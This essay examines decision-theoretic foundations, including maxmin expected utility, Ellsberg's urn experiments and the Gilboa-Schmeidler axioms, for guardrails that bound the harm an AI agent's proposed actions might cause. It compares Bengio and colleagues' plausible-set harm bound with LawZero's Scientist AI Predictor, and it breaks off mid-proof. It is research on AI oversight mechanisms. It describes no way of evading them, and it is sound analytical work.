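# Maxmin expected utility and ambiguity aversion as foundations for cautious bounds on harm

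## What is the cautious rule for bounding harm, and what does it depart from?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome of each option is uncertain. Its standard account assumes a chooser who can assign a probability to every way the world might turn out and picks the option with the best average result. Since the 1960s, a smaller literature has studied people who lack such probabilities or do not trust the ones they have. Many of them show ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over comparable bets with unknown ones. The best-known rule in that literature, maxmin expected utility, values each option by its worst average result over a set of probability distributions. AI safety researchers have arrived at a similar rule from a different starting point. They want a check that stops an AI system from acting when at least one reasonable account of the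 world gives the act too high a chance of causing harm.

### The plausible set and the harm bound

One such check is the guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by testing a system on sample cases, which Bengio calls spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A guardrail instead estimates the probability that each proposed act will cause harm, and refuses the act if the estimate is above a set threshold.

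The estimate depends on which hypothesis about the world is right. A hypothesis here is a complete probabilistic account of the world, which gives a probability to any data the system might see and a probability of harm to every act. The system starts with a prior weight for each hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule, so a hypothesis's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the observed data. Harm is a yes-or-no event. Developers need not define it in full, since two hypotheses can predict the same outcome for an act but differ on whether that outcome counts as harm.

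Bengio and colleagues explain their rule with a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. The committee could average its members' estimates of how likely an act is to do harm, which works if most members agree with the one who is right but can fail otherwise. If the committee takes the highest estimate instead, the correct estimate cannot be higher. However, real theories are not equally credible, and among enough of them, one will predict disaster from almost any act. If the committee always counted that theory's estimate, it would never act, so it needs to exclude theories that are not credible enough.

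The requirement works as follows. List the hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on in order of decreasing posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, and choose a number κ between 0 and 1, the plausibility cutoff. Keep hypothesis hₙ if

wₙ ≥ κ · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

that is, if its weight is at least κ times the summed weight of itself and everything above it. The hypotheses that pass form the plausible set. The harm bound of an act is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the plausible set gives it, and the guardrail refuses the act when the harm bound exceeds c, the acceptable-harm threshold. (Bengio and colleagues write the cutoff as α, a letter that decision theorists use for something else, hence κ.)

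The leading hypothesis always passes. Weights fall and the running total rises down the list, so once one hypothesis fails, all the later ones fail too.

Here is a small case with three hypotheses and a threshold of c = 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
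| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| h₃ | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The posterior average (the sum of the last column) is 0.042, so a guardrail that used the average would accept the act. With κ = 0.1, the plausible set consists of h₁ and h₂, the harm bound is 0.04, and the guardrail again accepts the act. With κ = 0.04, the set includes all three hypotheses, the harm bound rises to 0.50, and the guardrail refuses the act.

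At κ = 0.1 the harm bound is lower than the average, because the cutoff excludes the hypothesis that supplied more than half of the average. So the harm bound isn't always the more cautious rule. With a threshold of 0.041, a guardrail using the average would refuse this act, while one using the harm bound would allow it. In a simulated gambling task, Bengio and colleagues found that intermediate cutoffs sometimes led to more harm than averaging did. The bound also jumps from 0.04 to 0.50 when the cutoff is lowered from just above 0.05 to exactly 0.05.

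The paper's Proposition 4.5 gives a guarantee when the cutoff κ is low enough. Let δ be the tolerated chance of failure. If κ is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the harm bound, for any act and at any time. The proposition requires a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a prior weight above zero. It does not require independent observations, which matters because an agent's acts change what it sees next.

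The condition on κ is hard to meet. If the true hypothesis started with a prior weight of 0.1, a guarantee at the 95 per cent level requires κ to be below 0.005. Both cutoffs in the example are far too large, since κ = 0.04 gives a guarantee of only 60 per cent and κ = 0.1 gives none. If the true hypothesis started at one in a million, κ has to be below 0.00000005. The prior weight of the true hypothesis is also unknown, because nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

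A low cutoff also lets more hypotheses into the plausible set, and any one of them can block an act. The set is always finite, because each further member must multiply the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − κ), and the total cannot exceed 1. With a leading weight of 0.70, the set can hold at most nine hypotheses at κ = 0.04 and at most 72 at κ = 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The bound is the harm probability of the hypothesis for which posterior weight times harm probability is largest. In the example that hypothesis is h₃, with a product of 0.025, so the bound is 0.50 and the guardrail refuses. The bound holds permanently after some finite number of observations, but the proposition does not specify how many, and Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws unrealistic.

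One version of the product rule does not require independence. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.1, the example gives 0.025 / 0.005 = 5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Using the plausible set is worth the extra complication here because its harm bound never exceeds 1.

All of this assumes that something can supply the weights and the harm probabilities. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author described the work as basically maths plus some toy experiments, and noted that it assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, a device that can work out those numbers from the data.

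### The rule and Scientist AI

Bengio has since set out to build the oracle. In 2025 he and a dozen co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. According to their abstract, it could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build despite the risks. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio announced a nonprofit for safety research, and Scientist AI is now at the centre of its work. In this plan, an agent proposes an act, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and a guardrail decides whether to allow the act. The 2024 rule is one way to make that decision.

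LawZero's main publication of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), takes a different approach in its formal safety case for the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. The Predictor approximates a single posterior probability for each question, which averages over hypotheses, and no step in the procedure takes a maximum over a plausible set. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the answer goes out with the probability of harm if the system stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer when the rise reaches a threshold. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.042, the odds grow by a factor of 4.3 and the log-odds by about 1.47.

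For caution, the designers should instead choose a threshold that leaves a margin for errors in the estimate, and the Predictor should keep some probability on the hazardous reading when a statement's meaning is unclear. But that reading counts only in proportion to its probability. In the running example, h₃ would contribute 0.025 to the estimate, whereas under the 2024 rule with κ = 0.04 it sets the bound at 0.50.

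The guarantees also differ. Proposition 4.5 concerns the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, whereas the 2026 theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and it measures danger by the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They do not cite the 2024 paper, so it is hard to tell whether LawZero has given up the maximum or only set it aside. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes the guardrail only as withholding any answer it rates too risky. According to *AI Safety* (September 2026), the Predictor is to estimate likely benefits and uncertainty as well as harms before any consequential action.

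Both designs limit risk one decision at a time, but small risks add up. If 25 acts each have an independent 0.05 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 0.72. The 2026 safety case also sets a threshold for the whole run of answers, but concedes that limiting the risk of each answer does not guarantee that the system will stay within that overall threshold.

### Expected utility and its axioms

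The 2026 guardrail averages over hypotheses, as standard decision theory prescribes. Anyone who defends the cautious rule has to answer the arguments for averaging.

A state of the world settles everything the chooser is unsure about, so exactly one state is actual. An act f is an option, described by the outcome f(s) it yields in each state s. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If each state s has probability p(s), the expected utility of f is the sum of p(s) · u(f(s)) over all states.

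Subjective expected utility is the view that a rational chooser maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, which need not come from any known frequency. Leonard Savage gave the view its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He derived the probabilities from axioms for preferences between acts, rather than simply assuming them. He proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with one probability distribution and one utility function.

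The guardrail fits easily into this scheme. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over states. A follower of Savage who gives h₁, h₂ and h₃ weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 averages them into one distribution. If harm has a utility of −1 and no harm has a utility of 0, the expected utility of the act in the example is −0.042, the negative of the posterior average.

The sure-thing principle matters most here among Savage's axioms. It says that a preference between two acts must not depend on states in which they give the same outcome. Suppose a driver is choosing between two routes that both lead to the same detour if a certain bridge is closed. Whether the detour takes one hour or five should not affect which route she prefers, because her choice only makes a difference when the bridge is open and there is no detour. Expected utility obeys the principle because each state adds its own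 term to the sum, and equal terms cancel when one compares two acts. A maximum over hypotheses has no separate terms to cancel, so changing the length of the detour may change which hypothesis is worst for one route but not for the other.

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a version of the theory that is easier to work with, and most later work on ambiguity uses it. They distinguish horse lotteries, where the outcome depends on which state is actual and the odds are not given, from roulette lotteries, where the odds are known. An act in their setting yields a roulette lottery in each state, so acts can be mixed. In each state, the half-and-half mixture of f and g gives a one-half chance of what f yields there and a one-half chance of what g yields there.

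Anscombe and Aumann's central axiom is independence, which requires that mixing two acts with a third leave their ranking unchanged. Someone weakly prefers f to g if and only if they weakly prefer a mixture of f with any act h to a mixture of g with h in the same proportion. The idea is close to the sure-thing principle, since h contributes the same thing to both mixtures. Anscombe and Aumann add four more axioms: preferences are complete and transitive, they have no sudden breaks, an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and the chooser isn't indifferent between all acts. All five hold exactly when the chooser maximises expected utility with a unique probability distribution and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

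Ranking acts by their harm bound violates independence, as the running example shows with new harm probabilities. Take κ = 0.1, so that the plausible set is h₁ and h₂. Let act f have a harm probability of 0.08 under h₁ and 0 under h₂, and let act g have 0 under h₁ and 0.08 under h₂. Both are harmless under h₃. The harm bound is 0.08 for both, so they tie. Now mix each of them half and half with g. Mixing g with itself leaves its bound at 0.08, but mixing f with g gives a harm probability of 0.04 under both h₁ and h₂, so the bound is 0.04 and the two no longer tie. With c = 0.05, the guardrail refuses both f and g but accepts a coin toss between them, provided it evaluates the toss and what follows as a single act. Posterior averages satisfy independence, since the mixture's average of 0.038 is exactly halfway between 0.056 for f and 0.020 for g.

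The guardrail refuses both f and g but allows a coin toss between them. One reason to allow the toss is that the probability of harm is 0.04 whichever of the two hypotheses is true, which neither f nor g alone can guarantee. One reason to object is that once the coin lands, the agent will do an act the guardrail has just refused. Much of the disagreement over ambiguity aversion is about which of these two points matters more.

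### Risk and ambiguity

The cautious rule relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases where one can measure the probabilities, from the symmetry of a die or from long records such as a fire insurer's. He called unmeasurable cases "uncertainty", as when an entrepreneur judges a venture that has no real precedent. Decision theorists now mostly call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. On Savage's account the distinction does not matter for rational choice, because anyone who satisfies his axioms acts as if every uncertainty were a risk.

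For the guardrail, the harm probability that each hypothesis gives an act is a matter of risk, and which hypothesis is right is a matter of ambiguity. Suppose a new act has a harm probability of 0.042 under all three hypotheses. Someone who maximises expected utility and cares only about harm must be indifferent between this act and the one in the running example. At κ = 0.04 the cautious guardrail accepts the new act, whose harm bound is 0.042, and refuses the old one, whose bound is 0.50. Greater concern about harm cannot reproduce this pattern. Savage's theory lets a chooser be as averse to harm as they like, and a guardrail that uses averages can lower its threshold to 0.03, but then it refuses both acts and still cannot take account of disagreement between the hypotheses.

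Knight's entrepreneur has no probabilities to work with, whereas the guardrail has a posterior weight for every hypothesis. It uses the weights to choose which hypotheses to consult and then ignores them, so within the plausible set h₃, with a weight of 0.05, counts as much as h₁, with 0.70. A follower of Savage will ask why the rule discards probabilities that are already available. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the weights depend on a prior which nobody has much reason to trust, or that they want to limit harm under the hypothesis that is actually true, which low average harm across the hypotheses does not guarantee.

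## What do Ellsberg's choices show, and who makes them?

A central idea of Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) is that people can have probabilities and still decline to rely on them. Ellsberg, an economist, was willing to assume that people can always weigh rival hypotheses and arrive at a probability for every event. But he thought they might act differently depending on how far they trust that probability. Their trust depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and whether it all points the same way. Even plentiful information can be ambiguous if it conflicts.

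### Two problems with urns

In the two-urn problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw it. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on within an urn, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with known contents. No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, they must think black does too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

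Frank Knight had imagined the same comparison forty years earlier, but he wrote that someone who did not know the proportion would have to bet as if the chances were equal. After seeing a sample of two red and two black balls from the unknown urn, Ellsberg's respondents were less reluctant to draw from it, but they would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that people choose this way because they know too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability distribution, so they consider a set of them and apply the maxmin rule. If the set includes every possible proportion of red balls, the worst-case chance of winning a bet on either colour is 0 for the unknown urn and 0.5 for the known urn. If the set includes only proportions between 40% and 60% red, the worst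 case for the unknown urn is 0.4, so people following the rule still choose the known urn.

The three-colour problem tests the sure-thing principle directly. Ellsberg used 90 balls, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use 120. Of these, 40 are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet pays 10 if the ball has one of the colours named in the bet, and nothing otherwise. People usually prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. If one probability distribution lay behind both choices, they would require

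P(black) > P(red), and

P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), hence P(red) > P(black),

which is a contradiction. Aversion to risk doesn't help, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs and an expected utility maximiser will always take the one with the better chance of the prize.

The worst-case rule reproduces the choices. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents a belief. Here it contains every distribution in which black has a probability of 1/3 and red and yellow share the other 2/3 in any way. If utility equals the payoff, the four bets have these values.

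| Bet | Expected payoff | Lowest expected payoff | Where the lowest value occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 10 × 1/3 | 3.33 | Everywhere in the set |
| Red | 10 × P(red) | 0 | No red balls |
| Black or yellow | 10 × (1/3 + P(yellow)) | 3.33 | No yellow balls |
| Red or yellow | 10 × 2/3 | 6.67 | Everywhere in the set |

Black beats red by 3.33 to 0, and red or yellow beats black or yellow by 6.67 to 3.33.

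Bets on black and on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. According to the sure-thing principle, adding a prize of 10 for yellow to both bets should therefore leave their ranking unchanged. But the chance of winning the bet on red, which depended on the unknown number of red balls, becomes known once yellow pays too. The bet on black had a known chance of winning, which now depends on the unknown number of yellow balls.

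The credal set does not have to be this wide. Suppose someone is sure that the urn holds between 36 and 44 red balls. The lowest expected payoff is then 3.00 for red and 6.33 for black or yellow, and the usual choices still follow. They follow from any range that extends to both sides of 40 red balls. So even if a person does use the worst-case rule, their choices here are very weak evidence of how many distributions they take seriously. This limits the use of Ellsberg's problems in defending a harm bound, because what the guardrail refuses depends heavily on the number of hypotheses in the plausible set.

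Ellsberg also pointed out that cruder kinds of caution fail to explain the pattern. Each of the four bets can pay either 0 or the full prize, so someone who looks only at the worst possible payoff, or at a weighted average of the worst and the best, will be indifferent between all of them. Maxmin expected utility predicts the usual choices because it evaluates each bet using the worst probabilities, while keeping the known ones fixed. People who make these choices are also willing to treat the chance of a black ball as one third.

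### Gains, losses and unlikely events

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but later experimenters have found the same preference in bets like his. In *Off the charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion in every country when the students stood to gain, but the aversion was much weaker when they stood to lose.

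In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested gains and losses in a single design. Each of the 501 subjects took part in only one of seven versions. A subject chose between two opaque bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. The bags had either two colours, for an even chance, or ten, for a one-in-ten chance. Everyone began with €20. In four of the versions, subjects could either win another €20 or lose what they had.

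After this choice, each subject compared the unknown bag with a list of known probabilities. The experimenters used the answers to estimate which known probability the subject thought was as good as the unknown bag. They classed subjects as neutral if the answers were consistent with indifference to ambiguity. The table shows how many chose the unknown bag. Its last column gives the pattern in earlier studies, for which Kocher and colleagues cite a survey by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015).

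| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, all subjects | Chose the unknown bag, excluding neutral subjects | Earlier studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win €20, even chance | 38.9% of 72 | 15.4% of 26 | Aversion |
| Lose €20, even chance | 47.9% of 73 | 64.7% of 17 | Seeking |
| Win €20, one in ten | 57.7% of 71 | 71.4% of 21 | Seeking |
| Lose €20, one in ten | 63.0% of 73 | 28.0% of 25 | Aversion |

Across all subjects, the known bag had more than a slight majority only in Ellsberg's own case, an even chance of a gain, and a majority of that size would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. Between 63 and 78 per cent of subjects in each row counted as neutral. Those who were not neutral fit the pattern from the survey, but there are few of them. The journal version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2017), also reports mostly neutrality or ambiguity seeking when choices involve losses or lower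 likelihoods.

In the comparisons with known probabilities, the non-neutral subjects treated an unknown even chance as equal to a known chance of 0.43, going by their median answer, for both gains and losses. They treated an unknown chance of one in ten as equal to a known chance of 0.15, again at the median and for both. A worst-case chooser with no reason to favour any colour would mark down every unknown chance of winning and mark up every unknown chance of losing. The median answers fit that pattern in two of the four cases and went the opposite way in the other two.

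*Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports a tendency that may explain part of this. Besides being averse to ambiguity, people treat unknown likelihoods as closer to fifty-fifty than they are, and so overweight extreme events. If they inflate a one-in-ten chance whether the event is good or bad, they will seek ambiguity for unlikely gains and avoid it for unlikely losses. But this tendency doesn't change an even chance, so it can't explain the figure of 0.43.

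In three further versions of the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, subjects could win or lose €10. At even chances, 34 per cent chose the unknown bag. With a nine-in-ten chance of winning, 58 per cent did, and with a one-in-ten chance of winning, 67 per cent did. Ambiguity aversion was not general here either, which matters because most real decisions involve both possible gains and possible losses.

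### Ambiguity and layered lotteries

A different line of research asks whether people who make Ellsberg's choices also make ordinary mistakes with probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, offered subjects bets on four boxes, each with ten red or black balls:

- Box 1 held five of each colour.
- Box 2 held an unknown mix.
- Box 3 held a number of red balls fixed by drawing one of eleven tickets, numbered 0 to 10.
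- Box 4 held either ten red balls or ten black ones, with equal chances.

Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each box and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a random offer exceeded that price, they sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise they kept it. In one round, 104 subjects bet for a prize of 2 Canadian dollars, and in another, 38 subjects bet for 20 dollars.

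Boxes 1, 3 and 4 all give a one-half chance of winning, but to see this for boxes 3 and 4 one has to combine two stages of chance, which decision theorists call reducing a compound lottery. In the $20 round, the average prices were $8.37 for box 1, $6.66 for the unknown box, $7.25 for box 3 and $7.74 for box 4. On average, subjects valued the unknown box least, but they also valued boxes 3 and 4 less than box 1, even though every chance in them was known.

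Of the 23 subjects who gave boxes 1, 3 and 4 the same price, 22 gave the unknown box that price too. Among the other 119 subjects, 113 priced the unknown box differently from box 1. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this second group as ambiguity averse, but Halevy's count also includes people who priced the unknown box higher than box 1.

These numbers probably overstate the link. Both tests require exactly equal prices, so a subject who sets prices imprecisely will tend to fail both. Also, 17 subjects priced every box at exactly half the prize, and they may have worked out the expected value or picked a round number. The link remains when they are excluded, though.

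Halevy's results fit poorly with maxmin expected utility as a description of how people choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which builds on Anscombe and Aumann's roulette lotteries, assumes that people treat known odds as expected utility requires. An ambiguity-averse subject should then price the three boxes with known odds equally and the unknown box lower. Only one of the 142 subjects did this. About 70 per cent fitted one of two other patterns, both of which involve treating layered lotteries differently from simple ones.

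*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) makes it less likely that Ellsberg's choices come only from poor arithmetic, in which case they would tell us little about rational caution. Most subjects, who included policy makers as well as students, reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the probabilities were simple enough. Their attitudes to ambiguity were still related to their attitudes to layered uncertainty, but much more strongly when the second layer was subjective than when its odds were known. This suggests that many people can do the arithmetic and still treat missing odds as a separate problem.

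### Rigged odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the choices are a different kind of mistake. They build on a remark by the game theorist Roger Myerson, who noted in 1991 that people usually offer bets only when they have special information. Anyone who bets on a horse or buys a used car therefore has good reason to be suspicious of what they don't know. People learn to avoid unknown odds, and they keep the habit in laboratory experiments, where nobody is trying to cheat them.

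The habit is sound when an opponent controls the odds. Suppose the person offering the bet can fill the urn after hearing which colour the subject has chosen. If the subject bets on red, the opponent leaves out all the red balls, and the chance of winning is 0. This is also the worst-case value over all proportions, so the maxmin rule gives the right answer in this game. The rule gives the same answer in an experiment where someone filled the urn beforehand without knowing the bet, but there is no good reason for that answer there.

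Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that their account needs no change to standard decision theory and explains more. Their account explains when avoiding unknown odds makes sense, whereas a theory that treats ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste does not. It also fits Halevy's results, if the subjects who are good at combining probabilities are also better at noticing when a habit does not apply.

Ellsberg had already considered a rigged urn. He thought a subject's suspicions would simply affect the weights they gave to the different proportions. Since his respondents did not mind which colour they bet on in the unknown urn, any suspicions they had must have balanced out.

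Later experiments offer a stronger reply because they let subjects choose their own colour. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, subjects chose before they knew anything about the bets and after the experimenters had filled the unknown bag, so nobody could have rigged it against a particular subject. Even so, 61 per cent preferred the known bag when they had an even chance of winning. Halevy's subjects also chose their own colours, and on average they priced the unknown box lowest.

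Subjects who are free to choose the colour can even remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide. If a fraction r of the balls is red, they win with probability r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is one half whatever r is. This is the same hedge as the coin toss between two refused acts in the guardrail example. Ellsberg deliberately ruled it out in his own problem by not letting respondents choose the colour.

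These experiments show that subjects were not responding correctly to a real risk of cheating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein never claimed otherwise. They attribute the choices to a habit, which can persist where it serves no purpose, so showing that rigging was impossible does not refute them. The results for losses and for unlikely gains are a bigger problem for their account. An opponent who controls the bag will fill it to the subject's disadvantage whether the subject stands to win or to lose, and whether the chance is large or small. The habit should therefore produce ambiguity aversion in every row of the table, but among the non-neutral subjects two rows show the opposite. Defenders could say that people learn the habit only from offers of fairly likely gains, but then the account explains little beyond Ellsberg's original case.

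Even if the account is right, it doesn't count against every cautious rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that refusing a gamble is rational when the party offering it may know more or can influence the odds. A guardrail could be in that position if the agent proposing the acts has its own goals and better information about the acts' effects than the guardrail has. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would want designers to model such a case as a game with an opponent, so that the level of caution depends on what the opponent knows and wants.

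### From how people choose to how they should choose

Even if most people did make Ellsberg's choices, it would not follow that the choices are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who compared inferring that a choice is rational because most people make it to asking people for the sum of 2 and 2, getting an average of 4.31 and announcing that as the answer. He said it would be better to teach them arithmetic.

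The comparison is not quite fair because Savage's axioms, unlike arithmetic, have no proof independent of what people find plausible. He defended the sure-thing principle partly by saying that he knew of almost no other principle of decision that people accept so readily. If thoughtful people understand the principle and still reject it in a particular case, they weaken that defense.

It therefore matters whether people stand by their choices after someone has explained the conflict. Gilboa and Schmeidler later proposed a test of this kind, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt. Under this test, a choice is rational for a person if they do not regret it when shown an analysis of the decision that adds no new information. Some common errors clearly fail. For example, people often judge an event to be less likely than one special case of it, and they are typically embarrassed when they see why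 this is impossible.

Ellsberg reported that many of his respondents were not embarrassed by their choices. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa was tempted to violate them but felt guilty. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, were dismayed to find that they wanted to keep their choices. Ellsberg admitted that he was reluctant to test Savage again. These reports show that an informed person can reject the sure-thing principle on reflection. They do not show how common this is, because Ellsberg gave no counts and the people he named were experts who had thought about the subject for years.

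Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the test is incomplete if people consider only a single choice between bets. A person may be comfortable with Ellsberg's choices until they see what the same preferences lead to when information arrives in steps, such as taking sunk costs into account. On this view, the choices are rational only if the person is willing to accept those consequences too.

The evidence is even less helpful for a harm bound, which concerns an unlikely loss. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, 63 per cent of subjects facing a one-in-ten chance of losing €20 chose the unknown bag, the opposite of what a worst-case rule recommends. Only 7 of the 25 non-neutral subjects did so, so about 39 of the 48 neutral subjects did, far more than expected if they were indifferent and chose at random. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that people with mild attitudes to ambiguity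 can end up in the neutral group, so some of the 48 may have slightly preferred the unknown odds.

Even this case differs from the guardrail's. A one-in-ten chance of loss is twice the running example's acceptable-harm threshold of 0.05, and the subjects were risking €20 that they had received at the start of the session.

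## Which axioms lead to judging an act by its worst plausible model?

Savage's argument for expected utility rests on his axioms, not on what most people choose. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published an axiomatic foundation for maxmin expected utility. The rule itself was older, and they credit Cedric Smith with suggesting in 1961 that people use an interval of prior probabilities when they cannot settle on one. Gilboa and Schmeidler found conditions on preferences that hold exactly when a person chooses as if judging each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. A critic who finds the rule too cautious can therefore ask which condition to reject.

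### The six axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use Anscombe and Aumann's setting of roulette lotteries and mixed acts. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so its odds are known. Below, f ≿ g means the chooser finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means they strictly prefer f, and f ∼ g means they are indifferent. Both λ and μ are proportions strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Formula | In plain words |
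| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Certainty independence | f ≻ g if and only if λf + (1 − λ)h ≻ λg + (1 − λ)h, for every constant act h | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then λf + (1 − λ)h ≻ g ≻ μf + (1 − μ)h for some λ and μ | No act is so bad, or so good, that even the smallest chance of it decides the matter. |
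| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ∼ g, then λf + (1 − λ)g ≿ f | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The chooser cares about something. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard all of these axioms as standard except certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Both follow from Anscombe and Aumann's full independence axiom, which allows h to be any act. Every expected utility maximiser therefore satisfies all six axioms.

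Continuity is a standard axiom, but it matters when the subject is harm because it rules out refusing every chance of a catastrophe, however small, whatever the benefit.

### The theorem

A preference satisfies the first five axioms in the table if and only if there are a utility function u for lotteries and a credal set C such that

f ≿ g exactly when min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)],

where each minimum runs over all the distributions P in C, and E_P is the expected value under P. The set is non-empty, closed and convex. Convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means that it contains the limits of its members. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

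If non-degeneracy also holds, the set is unique. (If it fails, the chooser is indifferent between all acts, and any set represents their preferences.) Two choosers with the same utilities but different credal sets must therefore disagree about some pair of acts. Suppose one thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red, and the other thinks that between 45% and 55% are. Each can either bet on red or take a known 42% chance of the same prize. The first takes the known chance, because the bet's worst case is a 40% chance of winning. The second takes the bet, because its worst case is 45%.

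The distributions in C need only be finitely additive, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up for finitely many events but not necessarily for infinitely many. The theorem covers acts with finitely many outcomes, and Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the preference extends uniquely to all bounded acts.

### How the proof works

Checking that minimum expected utility over a set of plausible models satisfies the axioms is easy, but deriving that set from the preferences alone is harder.

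The proof starts with constant acts, which amount to lotteries with known odds. For these acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the utility function u.

The next step is to give every act a value. Monotonicity implies that an act is no better than the best lottery it can yield and no worse than the worst. Continuity implies that some mixture of those two lotteries is exactly as good as the act, and the utility of that mixture is the act's value. If winning a bet has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, a value of 0.4 means that the chooser is indifferent between the bet and a known 0.4 chance of winning.

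An act's utility profile lists the utility it yields in each state. Two acts with the same profile are equally good in every state, so by monotonicity they have the same value. One can therefore write the value as a function I of the profile alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that I has four properties, for any profiles a and b and any constant k:

- I is monotone, so raising the utility in some states never lowers the value. This comes from the monotonicity axiom.
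- I is homogeneous, so I(ka) = k · I(a) when k is positive. This comes from certainty independence, by mixing an act with a lottery whose utility is 0.
- I is additive in constants, so I(a + k) = I(a) + k. This also comes from certainty independence.
- I is superadditive, so I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). This is where uncertainty aversion comes in.

I is superadditive, meaning that I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). If a and b have the same value, uncertainty aversion implies that their half-and-half mixture is worth at least as much as either, and doubling the mixture gives the inequality. If a is worth more than b, adding the difference to b as a constant makes their values equal. The same argument then applies, and subtracting the constant from both sides gives the inequality for a and b.

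When there are only two states, these properties are enough to finish the proof. For an urn of red and black balls, let r be the value of a bet on red, whose profile is (1, 0), and let q be the value of a bet on black, whose profile is (0, 1). Any profile (x, y) with x ≥ y consists of the constant y plus x − y bets on red, so it is worth y + r(x − y). Similarly, a profile with y ≥ x is worth x + q(y − x). So r and q determine the value of every act. The two bets together yield 1 in both states, so r + q ≤ 1 by superadditivity. Now let the probability of red range from r to 1 − q. If x ≥ y, the expected utility is lowest when red has probability r, and it equals y + r(x − y), as required. If r = q = 0.4, for example, the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

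With more states, the proof needs a geometric step. Take any profile b with a positive value and rescale it to b′ = b/I(b), so that its value is 1. Consider two collections of profiles:

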